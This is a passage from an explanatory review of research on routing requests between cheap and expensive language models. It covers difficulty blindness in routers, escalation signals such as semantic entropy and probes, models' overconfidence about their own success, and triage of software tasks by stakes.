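The last column is the most relevant to whether a router can recognise hard tasks. It gives Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, a rank correlation based on every pair of questions that differ in difficulty and that the router sent to models of different ability. Gamma is the share of these pairs in which the harder question went to the more capable model, minus the share in which it went to the weaker one. Perfect sorting gives +1 and random sorting gives about 0.

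The highest correlation between question difficulty and model ability in any setting was Azure's +0.18, meaning the harder question went to the more capable model in about 59 of 100 pairs of questions. The researchers took each model's ability from a public index that did not list every model at the exact setting they used. They therefore varied the uncertain scores at random 1,000 times, and the highest correlation in any run was +0.19.

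### Difficulty, length and subject

Wang and colleagues call this weak response to difficulty *difficulty blindness*. The clearest case is OpenRouter's standard router on its high setting, whose correlation of −0.16 means it was somewhat more likely to send the harder of two questions to the weaker model. There is little reason for a router that maximises accuracy per dollar to send the very hardest questions to the stronger model, since the gain from doing so is largest for questions of middling difficulty.

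Five settings also showed *length reversal*, which means sending questions with long answers to cheaper models. Accuracy per dollar rewards this too, so a router may send one-word trivia to the expensive model and a spreadsheet task with a several-page answer to the cheap one. Not Diamond's quality setting sent the question with the longer expected answer to the cheaper model in about 62% of pairs. Length reversal makes under-escalation more likely, because questions with longer answers also tended to be harder.

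*Semantic matching* means choosing a model by the subject or source of a question. If the maths questions in its training data were mostly hard, a router may learn to send all maths questions, even 7 × 8, to the expensive model. Most of the commercial routers sent nearly all of a benchmark's questions to one model. Within a benchmark, most showed no clear tendency to send harder questions to more capable models.

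Li and colleagues found signs of the same behaviour in research routers. The best routers did about as well as a rule that sends every question in a dataset to the model that does best on that dataset. Replacing the encoder with a much weaker one made no significant difference, as one would expect if the routers only needed to distinguish maths from code.

The coin had some advantages. The researchers picked its two models knowing how well all 26 had done, and Google had released Gemini 3.7 Flash less than two weeks before the test. When the researchers limited the coin to models each router could have used, five of the 14 settings tied with it and the other nine still lost to it. Some routers were also designed for other goals. OpenRouter's router picks the models its users call most often for a type of task, and vLLM's has no mechanism for saving money. None of this affects the correlations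 with difficulty, which don't depend on the coin.

### When there is little to route

Wang and colleagues then built a router that does respond to difficulty. A 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5, reads the question without answering it. A small neural network uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, to predict how many models would fail the question. The router sends questions to Opus 5 if the predicted number is above a threshold and sends the rest to Gemini 3.7 Flash.

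The difficulty predictions were fairly good on familiar subjects, but they did not improve accuracy. At every budget, the router's accuracy was either within the margin of error of choosing at random between the same two models or slightly lower. The researchers attribute this to a well-chosen pair of models, which leaves little for routing to improve. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less. Even on questions that at least half of the models failed, Opus 5 led by only about 7 points, with a margin of error just as large.

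They then replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash with a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, expecting that a weaker cheap model would leave more to gain from routing. Instead, the coin clearly outperformed the routers. Even a router given each question's true difficulty scored 6.4 points lower than the coin at $40 per 1,000 questions. The hardest questions cost the most to escalate, and Opus 5 still failed many of them.

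Recognising difficult questions well can lower a router's accuracy per dollar. Wang and colleagues propose a standard that rewards a router for escalating the 26% of questions that at least half of the models failed. By that standard, their router did better than random routing at most budgets on familiar subjects. But the standard rests on their value judgement that even unsolvable questions should go to the stronger model. An operator who cares only about right answers would see no benefit.

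### Where routers do save money

Other tests found that routers can save money. Li and colleagues compared routers that could choose among 13 leading models. Their baseline was GPT-5, the most accurate of the 13. The best routers were about 4% more accurate than GPT-5 in relative terms. When set to match GPT-5's accuracy instead, they cut costs by up to 31.7%.

The routers must have found questions on which a cheaper model was as good as GPT-5 or better, because sending questions to a weaker model at random would have lowered accuracy on average. In Li and colleagues' data, much cheaper models matched the leading ones on some mathematics and question-answering tests.

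The winning router, Avengers-Pro, groups similar questions into clusters and looks up which model offers the best trade-off between accuracy and cost in each. Its success therefore fits the view that routers mostly recognise a question's subject. Some of the benchmark's creators also developed Avengers-Pro. The savings figure comes from the setting that turned out cheapest on the test questions, but a company would have to choose its setting in advance.

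Not every router in the test saved money. OpenRouter's commercial router, which had its own pool of models, was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5 in relative terms. Research routers also did badly on questions that few models answered correctly. On questions that at most three of 20 small models got right, two of the best methods succeeded less than a quarter of the time.

Results were also mixed in RouterArena, a 2025 benchmark on which Lu and colleagues tested 12 routers with 8,400 questions from 44 subject categories. They compared each router with the best model it could have used. vLLM's router and a research router called CARROT cut costs by roughly 35% while losing less than 2% of accuracy. NIRT-BERT matched the accuracy of its best model but cost 3.8 times as much, because it often picked more expensive models that were no better.

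The 35% saving is weaker evidence of the router's skill than it seems. In the commercial test, always using Gemini 3.7 Flash, with no router, would have saved 96% for a loss of 1.6 points. A company that now sends every request to its most expensive model can save a lot by using a cheaper one more often, even without a router that sorts requests well.

The typical error in RouterArena was over-escalation, with most routers relying too heavily on their strongest model when a smaller one would do. A router that can't judge difficulty will make both this error and the opposite one, seen in the commercial routers' trouble with hard questions. Its cost setting determines which is more common.

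RouterArena also put an irrelevant keyword in front of each question and counted how often each router's choice of model changed. vLLM's router was the most stable, followed by RouteLLM, while kNN and NIRT-BERT were among the more sensitive. If an irrelevant word can change the choice, a user who wants a particular model could look for words that get it selected.

### Unfamiliar work

Most of these routers had been trained on questions much like the ones in the test, an advantage they may lack in use. To measure how much this helped their difficulty predictor, Wang and colleagues left out one of the eight subject categories during training, tested the predictor on that category, and repeated this for the other seven.

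The predictor correctly identified the harder of two questions about 80% of the time on familiar subjects but only 56% of the time on unfamiliar ones, which is close to guessing. Accuracy fell less when both questions came from the same benchmark, from about 70% to 64%. The predictor could still partly sort questions by difficulty within a new subject, but it could not estimate how hard the subject was overall. Some of the drop may come from the test itself, which combined scores from eight separately trained predictors whose scales did not necessarily match.

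This pattern is awkward for a triager because, when a new kind of work arrives, an operator first needs to know whether the cheap model can handle it at all.

In *Agent-as-a-Router*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test using CodeRouterBench, a collection they built of about 10,000 coding tasks with results from eight models. They trained routers on 7,080 short exercises, such as writing a function or a test. They then tested the routers on 2,919 similar exercises and on a set of long tasks in which a model had to navigate a codebase, plan changes and debug them.

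| Method | Similar short exercises | Unfamiliar long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of model | 38.8% | 31.3% |
| RouteLLM, matrix version | 46.2% | 8.9% |
| RouteLLM, BERT version | 47.2% | 21.4% |
| kNN | 47.2% | 14.3% |
| Fine-tuned small language model | 46.4% | 55.4% |
| Always Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.8% | 57.1% |
| ACRouter | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Oracle router | 57.0% | 75.9% |

On the short exercises, the trained routers all beat both random choice and always using Opus 4.6. On the long tasks, the four lightweight classifiers in the study scored between 8.9% and 21.4%, well below random choice. They probably did badly because they had learned which models were good at short exercises, and some of those models could not do long tasks. Qwen3.5-Plus, for example, solved 37% of the short exercises and less than 3% of the long tasks.

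One trained router, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters fine-tuned on the same exercises, avoided this failure. It scored 55.4% on the long tasks, far better than random choice but slightly worse than sending every task to Opus 4.6.

These percentages come from a small sample. CodeRouterBench lists 176 long tasks, but the results probably cover only 112, because every score except one is a whole multiple of 1/112. If so, the worst router solved 10 tasks and random choice solved 35, a difference too large to be a fluke. The gap between the fine-tuned model and Opus 4.6 would be two tasks, which means very little.

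ACRouter, the researchers' own system, did best because it kept learning during the test. After each task, it checked the resulting code, partly by running it, and stored the score. Before choosing a model for the next task, it looked up the ten most similar past tasks and the scores of the models it had tried on them. But in a later run, GPT-5.4, used for every long task, solved 75% of them, more than any router had.

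Zhou and colleagues also tested a much more capable model than the usual router, asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 to pick a model for each short exercise. It scored 41.4%, less than always using Opus 4.6. Telling it the type of each exercise did not help. When they gave it each model's past scores by type of exercise, its score rose to 47.7%, about the same as using a simple lookup table of those scores. Sonnet 4.6 could presumably understand the exercises, but without those scores it lacked information about which models were good at them.

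Past scores can't always predict how hard a request will be, because the request itself may not show it. "Fix the crash when I click Save" reads the same whether the cause is a typo or a design flaw spread over ten files. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ten times as much training data did not make the predictor better at sorting questions within an unfamiliar subject. Lu and colleagues suggest letting the router see part of a model's attempt, since the model may run into trouble that nobody could have predicted from the question.

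## Tests of whether a model knows its own limits

The routers in the last section judged a request without trying it. The internal state of the model that will answer the request, or its attempt at an answer, may be better evidence. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) began this line of research. It distinguished the chance that a model knows an answer, estimated before the model responds, from the chance that an answer it has already written is right.

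### Signals before and after an answer

Suppose a teacher asks a small model how many packs of 12 pens a school needs for 150 pupils. Before the model answers, an operator can ask it to state its chance of being correct, which requires only a short reply. The operator can also estimate that chance with a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. A probe requires even less compute, because the model only has to process the question.

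Once the model has answered, the operator can also use the confidence scores used in cascades. The scores that take the least extra computation come from the probability the model gave each token (a word or part of a word), because the model computes these probabilities anyway. If it gave "13" a probability of only 40%, it came close to writing something else.

A more expensive method is to ask the question several times and check whether the answers agree. *Semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning, so "13" and "thirteen packs" count as the same answer. A group containing a share *p* of the *k* answers contributes −*p* log *p*, and dividing the sum of these contributions by log *k* gives a score from 0 to 1. With ten answers, the score is 0 if they all agree, 1 if they all differ, and about 0.22 if eight are "13" and two are "12".

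*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on 250 school maths problems. It compared token probabilities with semantic entropy, which takes more compute because it measures disagreement among repeated answers to the same problem. Semantic entropy over ten answers separated the model's wrong answers from its right ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for token probabilities. Five answers worked as well as ten, but with three the AUROC fell to 0.79. Semantic entropy can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero.

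Token probabilities can still be useful when they are available at no extra cost. Bouchard tested nine scores that take little compute, most of them based on token probabilities, in two-model cascades. On average, each score raised accuracy by 2 to 8 percentage points over the best single model for the same budget.

Seeing its own answer does not always make a model much better at estimating its chance of success. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk*, asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, how likely it was to solve competition maths problems. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.86 before it answered and 0.88 afterwards, though the two figures come from different sets of problems.

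### Training a model to delegate

Models are usually poor at this without training. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained small models to choose between solving a question and delegating it to a stronger system. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers each training question five times. A maths question gets the label "solve" if at least one answer is right. The science questions are multiple-choice, so a guess can succeed, and at least three answers must be right. All other questions get the label "delegate".
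2. The model then sees each question without any answer, writes a short rationale and chooses to solve or delegate.
3. Reinforcement learning gives the choice a reward of +1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. The model makes several choices for each question, and training strengthens those that did better than the group's average. It starts with questions on which the choices varied, since identical choices earn identical rewards and teach nothing.
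4. After training, the model answers each test question five times. The researchers compare its choices with these new results, because training may have changed what it can solve.

They scored the choices with *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for solving and delegating. The F1 score for a decision is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is how often the decision is right when the model makes it, and recall *R* is how often the model makes the decision when it should. If a model can solve 80 of 100 questions and attempts all 100, 80% of its decisions are right. But its F1 is 0.89 for solving and 0 for delegating, so its macro F1 is only 0.44.

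These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model in the study:

| Training | Macro F1, maths | Solving ability kept, maths | Macro F1, science | Solving ability kept, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 100% | 0.46 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on labels alone | 0.40 | 10.5% | 0.49 | 37.3% |
| Fine-tuning on labels with the model's own rationales | 0.68 | 91.9% | 0.61 | 89.5% |
| Fine-tuning on labels with a stronger model's rationales | 0.69 | 73.1% | 0.55 | 81.1% |
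| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 98.8% | 0.67 | 102.1% |

After fine-tuning on the bare labels, six models kept an average of 34% of their performance in maths and 20% in science. One of them, OLMo2-7B, kept about 2% in maths and less than 1% in science. Presumably the models had learned to reply with a single word instead of working through a problem. An operator who trained a model to triage tasks this way would have to send nearly everything to the stronger model.

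Models trained with gentler kinds of fine-tuning kept most of their solving ability, but in maths they still made worse choices than models trained with reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning was smaller in science, and the largest model tested there, Qwen3-14B, did slightly better when fine-tuned on its own rationales.

A model can delegate the right number of questions but still delegate the wrong ones. After fine-tuning with a stronger model's rationales, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the maths questions, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its decisions were right, compared with 81.8% if it had attempted every question. Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct decisions to 87.8%.

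The study also compared self-assessment with other signals on the same maths questions, again using Qwen3-4B:

| Signal | What the model must write first | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best untrained method that sees only the question | No answer | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy | Five answers | 0.75 |
| Lowest token probability | One answer | 0.76 |
| Agreement among answers | Five answers | 0.78 |
| Self-assessment after reinforcement learning | About 150 tokens of rationale and decision | 0.80 |

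After training, the model could judge a question in advance about as well as the other methods could judge it from five finished answers.

Part of that skill may be recognising which benchmark a question comes from, as many routers do, because the maths test mixed ordinary school problems with hard competition problems. To measure this, the researchers shuffled each model's decisions within each benchmark, keeping the number of delegated questions in each the same. The real decisions scored only 3 to 10 points of macro F1 higher than the shuffled ones. Roughly 17 or more of the 27 points that Qwen3-1.7B gained from training could therefore come from recognising the benchmark.

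The skill carried over to some unfamiliar work. Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.63 on science after training only on maths, close to the 0.67 it reached after training on science, but Qwen3-4B scored 0.51 in the same test. On 722 Python problems, training on the better of the two subjects raised macro F1 from 0.36 to 0.64 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.41 to 0.63 for Qwen3-4B. On a new collection of competition maths problems, Qwen3-4B attempted 91% of the easiest and 6% of the hardest.

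The models still attempted too much. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on maths, chose to attempt 83% of the Python problems itself, although it solves only 58% in a single attempt. This may be partly because maths questions were labelled solvable in training if one attempt in five succeeded. A user normally gets one attempt, so an operator who wants a cautious triager should require more successes before labelling a question solvable.

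### Reading success from activations

Unlike training, a probe doesn't change the model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations at the end of each question, just before the answer began. They then fitted linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations, to predict whether the model would succeed.

On maths, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.85, depending on the model and how it produced its answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B it was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that used only the words in the question and 0.61 for one that used only its length. The probes had a smaller advantage on coding problems. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the probe reached 0.91 and the word-based classifier reached 0.86.

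The probes became less accurate as the model reasoned for longer. Raising gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to high increased the model's maths accuracy from 87% to 92% but lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe recovered most of the loss in this test but did much worse in a related one. This is a problem for triage because capable models increasingly rely on long reasoning, and activations recorded before the reasoning starts can't show how it will turn out.

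The researchers then used the probes to route each question to one of five options: two 7-billion-parameter models and gpt-oss-20b at three levels of effort. Each option answered a question five times and took a majority vote. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the router matched the best option's 92% accuracy at about 70% lower cost. On the 30 problems of a harder competition, AIME 2025, it matched the best option's 93% and cut the cost from $1.75 to $1.15, a saving of 34%, though the paper gives 37%. On easy school problems, routing was unnecessary because one cheap model was already as accurate as the most expensive option.

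Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained on maths problems works on code, so the savings they report apply to an operator whose future requests resemble past ones.

A probe can predict one model's success from another model's activations. In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) used the activations of open models to predict which questions closed models would answer correctly. Activations from Qwen3.5-122B predicted the success of Claude Sonnet 4 with an AUROC of 0.91. The average across 11 leading models was 0.86, against 0.80 for the best method based on a numerical summary of the text. Reading the activations added less than 1% to the cost. At its best, the router closed 46% of the gap between the strongest single model and a perfect router, but the test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training questions.

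In several cases, another model's activations predicted a model's success better than its own did. Much of what these probes detect must therefore be a property of the question, such as its difficulty, rather than a model's private knowledge of itself. There is also some evidence of self-knowledge from Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues' coding test, where the models' choices followed their own success rates more closely than an unrelated model's, even after allowing for what the two had in common.

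### Predicting failure and predicting whether help will work

Escalation helps only if the large model succeeds where the small one fails, and that is harder to predict than the small model's failure alone. In Pishehvar and colleagues' school maths test, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.87 for predicting the small model's errors, but only 0.73 for predicting the errors that the large model would correct.

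The labels in the self-assessment study describe only the small model. To test whether delegation helped, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues connected their trained models to Qwen3-235B, a much larger cloud model that answered 86% of the maths questions correctly. Qwen3-1.7B answered 60% correctly on its own. Its accuracy rose to 73% when it chose which questions to delegate, compared with 65% when the same number were delegated at random. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 69% to 80%, compared with 72% for random delegation.

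The random result implies that Qwen3-1.7B delegated roughly a fifth of the questions, which closed half the gap to the large model. The large model could solve most of these questions, so predicting that the small model would fail was nearly the same as predicting that delegating would help. The two predictions would differ more often with harder questions or a weaker helper.

They differ sharply when several kinds of help are available. Yang, Jiang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b 4,181 competition maths problems and four ways of working on each: answering directly, correcting itself, splitting the work among a planner, an executor and a reviewer, or holding a discussion among several copies of itself. The model stayed the same, so escalation meant using more computation. The table shows results on 423 test problems for each approach, for two methods of choosing between them, and for an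 oracle that picks the approach that works with the least computation.

| Method | Problems solved | Average tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 56.3% | 18,200 |
| Always self-correct | 78.5% | 47,600 |
| Always use planner, executor and reviewer | 84.9% | 401,900 |
| Always hold a group discussion | 88.9% | 622,100 |
| Let gpt-oss-120b choose | 73.8% | 71,300 |
| Self-correct if stated confidence is below 70 | 78.0% | 45,000 |
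| Oracle | 92.4% | 101,100 |

When gpt-oss-120b chose the approach, it under-escalated on 18.0% of problems and over-escalated on 33.3%. A simple rule based on each problem's difficulty rating under-escalated on 27.4% and over-escalated on 12.5%. Routers that used Llama and Gemma models under-escalated on 6% to 11% but over-escalated on 63% to 71%. Spending anything on a problem that no approach could solve counted as over-escalation.

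The confidence rule solved about as many problems as the better routers with fewer tokens, which the paper presents as a success. But always self-correcting solved slightly more than the confidence rule and used only 6% more tokens. It also solved more problems with fewer tokens than gpt-oss-120b's own choices did. On these problems, an operator would lose little by skipping triage and making self-correction the default.

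The model's stated confidence in its answer predicted fairly well whether any extra work would help, but it was poor at identifying the problems that only group discussion, the most expensive approach, could solve. These made up 4.2% of the problems, and ranking by low confidence found them with an average precision of 10%. On average, about nine in ten of the problems flagged this way either didn't need discussion or couldn't be solved by it.

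### Controls for a fair test

Pishehvar and colleagues found that a signal could score well and still be useless, because it added no information beyond the length of the problem. In their early experiments on computer-generated arithmetic, semantic entropy, calculated from ten answers per problem, reached AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.87 in two runs. Ranking the problems by the number of digits and operations, which a few lines of code can count without running a model, scored 0.84 and 0.83.

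On the school maths problems, semantic entropy scored 0.87 and a similar difficulty measure scored 0.65, even though the difficulty measure had the unfair advantage of counting the steps in the official solution. Without this comparison, the worthless result and the real one would have looked equally good. The paper therefore recommends always comparing a signal with a difficulty baseline, along with several other checks.

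A test should state whether the signal is meant to predict the small model's errors or the cases where escalation improves the answer. It should also compare accuracy with random escalation at the same cost. On the school problems, escalating the 56% with the highest entropy gave 52.8% accuracy, against 43.5% for a random 56%. Sending every problem to the large model gave only 48.4%, because the router kept some correct answers from the small model on problems the large model would have got wrong.

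A test also needs *headroom*, meaning that a perfect router must be clearly more accurate than the large model alone. On the generated arithmetic, a perfect router would have gained only 2 points, so no signal could have looked useful. Even without headroom, though, a router could still save money by matching the large model's accuracy with fewer calls to it.

The last check is to count the full cost of the signal. If the small model writes *k* answers to every question, the system escalates a share *r* of them, and a large-model answer costs γ times a small-model answer, the average cost per question is *k* + *r*γ. That is lower than the cost of always using the large model only if

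γ > *k*/(1 − *r*).

When the small model answered each question ten times and the router escalated 56% of questions, the router would have saved money only if the large model cost more than about 23 times as much as the small one. The researchers estimated relative cost from model size, and the large model was 12 times larger. By that estimate, the router would have cost 39% more than using the large model for everything. With five answers per question, it cost slightly less than the large model alone and was still more accurate.

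Results from small samples can also be misleading. In a pilot with 15 problems, token probabilities detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.86. With 96 problems, the AUROC was 0.43, slightly worse than guessing.

### How overconfident current models are

A model is overconfident if it predicts more successes than it achieves. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident about short programming tasks before attempting them. Most could still rank the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. More capable models were generally no better at this ranking, although newer Claude models were better than older ones.

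For triage, overconfidence matters less than ranking tasks poorly. An operator with past results can correct inflated confidence scores or set a higher threshold, but neither change can fix a poor ranking.

Overconfidence does more harm when the model makes the decision itself. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that each model could complete about half. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract after seeing its failures and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half and earned more, though it became no better at predicting which contracts it could complete.

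Studies from 2026 found that both small and frontier models made large errors in judging their own limits. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested two 9-billion-parameter models and GLM-5.2, a leading open model, on tasks that require typing commands into a computer. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that were at the frontier in February on 100 difficult coding tasks. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra predict which open conjectures in geometry it could settle.

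| Model | Task and time of prediction | Success rate | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Command-line tasks, before | 42% | 38 points |
| Tmax-9B | Command-line tasks, before | 55% | 22 points |
| GLM-5.2 | Command-line tasks, before | 73% | 13 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Coding tasks, after | 27% | 34 points |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Coding tasks, after | 35% | 38 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Coding tasks, after | 22% | 55 points |
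| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures, before | 10% | 51 points |

All three models predicted similar success rates, between about 77% and 86%. The small models look much more overconfident than GLM-5.2 mostly because they failed more often. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

The small models were also worse at recognising success afterwards. Suvarna and colleagues showed each model 32 attempts that Qwen3.5-9B had made at every task, and asked it to pick the one most likely to have worked. A random pick would have been right 42% of the time and a perfect judge 85%. Qwen3.5-9B was right 54% of the time and GLM-5.2 was right 65%.

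ChatGPT's overestimate in the conjecture test was partly a result of the test's design, because ChatGPT chose problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. A model that selects problems this way will tend to pick ones whose chances it has overestimated. ChatGPT's ranking of the problems was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.71. It settled 4 of the 17 problems it rated most highly and 5 of the other 70, although nine successes are too few for a precise estimate.

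A model's stated confidence also does little to identify wrong answers to ordinary questions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined 167 wrong answers from six companies' models and found that 120 (72%) came with a stated confidence of about 80 or more out of 100. A provisional re-marking of the answers lowered that share to about 50%. Choosing the most accurate model does not solve this. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

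Models may be overconfident partly because they favour their own work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's, whether or not it was right. The coding results were less consistent. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own code more favourably, but Gemini 3 Pro preferred GPT's code.

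### Confidence during long tasks

An operator has many chances to step in while an agent works for an hour, but in Kaddour and colleagues' coding tests, the models' confidence did not become more accurate as the work progressed. Before any work began, their estimates had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64. When a second copy of the same model reviewed the finished code without running the tests, the AUROCs were 0.51 to 0.58. The differences are within the margin of error, but the estimates clearly did not improve much once the model could see the code. The researchers suggest that plausible-looking code raises the reviewing model's confidence.

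Estimates made during the work were no more informative. Three quarters of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success had fallen to 17%, below its true success rate of 27%, and it had fallen slightly more on tasks the model went on to solve. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs made its estimates less overconfident, but GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad code. Asking three models for predictions in advance didn't help either. All three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

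Confidence at the end of a task was much more useful in tests of online research. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer questions that took many searches and report their confidence after every step. The last report separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal exceeded 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 when 90% of the way through. Final confidence was probably more useful here than in coding because an agent can check a candidate answer against the clues in the question, while a reviewer who can't run the tests has little to check code against.

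The midway reports were poor because agents often changed direction. On one English-language benchmark, agents explicitly changed approach at least once in 87% of attempts, for example by searching for a Nobel laureate's school after a search for ambassadors had failed. Low confidence in an abandoned search doesn't predict how the next one will go. Li, Yu and colleagues therefore recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low. Restarting after a finished attempt works for research but would be too late for an agent that might delete files or send money along the way.

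Training can improve an agent's early signal of failure. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter agent when the confidence it stated at each step matched the eventual outcome. In recorded household tasks, text adventures and online shopping, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. But a formula using only the step number and output length scored 0.79 to 0.86, because long attempts usually fail. With the effects of those two factors removed, the trained agent's confidence scored 0.63 to 0.81.

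When Hathidara trained the agent on live household tasks, it learned to tell from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An operator could use the agent's confidence to decide which tasks to hand over at the start, but not when to take over a failing attempt.

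## Tests of whether a cheap model can recognise high stakes

The signals in the last section predict whether a model will fail. In software, a task's difficulty is nearly unrelated to its danger, so these signals don't reliably pick out dangerous tasks. Changing one line in a permission check is easy, but a mistake there can expose every customer's records. Fixing a misaligned menu can take a day, even though the misalignment harms nobody.

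He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, measured this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks in which a model reads a report about an open-source program and has to fix the code. They measured a task's difficulty by how many of 16 public coding systems failed it. For stakes, they used three levels:

| Stakes | What a wrong fix would cause |
|---|---|
| Low | A cosmetic, formatting, documentation or log-message error |
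| Medium | A contained fault, such as a wrong return value or a crash in a rare case |
| High | Silent data corruption, a security bypass, irreversible deletion, or wrong results that other software uses before anyone notices |

The tasks were labelled in four ways: by keyword rules, by an AI judge that saw the correct fix, by an AI model that saw only the report, and by three people. The rank correlation between stakes and difficulty ranged from −0.109 to +0.047, where 0 means no relationship, and none of the four figures was statistically significant. The people labelled only 75 of the 300 tasks, too few to detect a correlation below about 0.23, but the other three methods covered them all.

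On these tasks, a triager that judged difficulty perfectly would find the high-stakes ones little more often than chance. Models that reason before answering don't reliably compensate by reasoning longer when the stakes are higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 20% more reasoning on high-stakes tasks than on low-stakes ones, and OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 31% more. For Qwen3-8B, the correlation between stakes and reasoning length was 0.002.

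### Rating stakes from a bug report

The triager in He et al. was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It read each report, along with any file names the report mentioned, and rated the stakes before any system attempted a fix. The same model produced the reference labels after also seeing the correct fix.

| Reference label | Rated low | Rated medium | Rated high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 47 | 13 | 0 | 60 |
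| Medium | 11 | 140 | 45 | 196 |
| High | 0 | 5 | 39 | 44 |

Qwen rated 39 of the 44 high-stakes tasks as high, a sensitivity of 88.6%. It also rated 45 of the other 256 tasks as high, a false-positive rate of about 18%. Fewer than half of its high ratings were therefore correct.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is far more capable, yet it found only 23 of the 44 (52.3%). It gave the top rating less often, and its false-positive rate was about 10%. But Qwen also had an unfair advantage, because the judge was another copy of Qwen and presumably shared its idea of what counts as serious. Some of Claude's misses may be disagreements about what counts as serious.

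Such disagreements can be large. When He and colleagues used a DeepSeek model as the judge, with the same instructions, it labelled 54.7% of the tasks high-stakes, compared with 14.7% for Qwen. The two judges gave the same label to only 48% of tasks. A sensitivity of 88.6% therefore means that Qwen can predict from the report how it would label the task after seeing the fix.

The human labels give some independent support. He and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Qwen's ratings from the report alone had a kappa of 0.52 with the human majority, and the judge that saw the fix had 0.50. But the human raters hadn't seen the fix either, so this comparison would not show whether a report had made a dangerous bug sound trivial.

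The maintainers' actions are better evidence, since they don't depend on anyone's reading of the report. Maintainers sometimes copy an important fix into older versions of a program that people still use. They did this for 8% of the fixes that the Qwen judge had labelled low-stakes, 21% of the medium ones and 42% of the high ones. Part of this pattern arises because some projects copy fixes more often than others. Within projects, the link between the judge's label and copying was weaker and not statistically significant.

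### Misses that depend on the cut-off

He and colleagues ran the same triager on five more sets of tasks. Across all six, it rated none of the 110 high-stakes tasks as low. With that many cases, the true rate of such errors is probably below 2.7%.

| Set of tasks | High-stakes tasks | Rated high |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 44 | 39 |
| SWE-bench Verified, database tasks only | 47 | 45 |
| Multi-SWE-bench mini (software) | 3 | 3 |
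| BIRD (database queries) | 3 | 3 |
| FinQA (questions about company finances) | 10 | 6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 3 | 0 |

Two sets of software tasks supply 91 of the 110 cases. The last three sets, which are not about fixing software, supply 16, and Qwen rated 9 of those as high. Those cases are too few to tell whether the skill carries over to other kinds of work.

He and colleagues conclude that no high-stakes task would go to the cheapest option, but this holds only if the operator also escalates every task rated medium. In their routing test, the budget covered escalating 75 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, and Qwen had rated 84 as high. Nine of the tasks rated high therefore stayed with the cheap systems, as did all the tasks rated medium, including five that were high-stakes. Escalating everything rated medium or above would have missed no high-stakes tasks, but 242 of the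 300 tasks would have been escalated.

### What routing by stakes achieved

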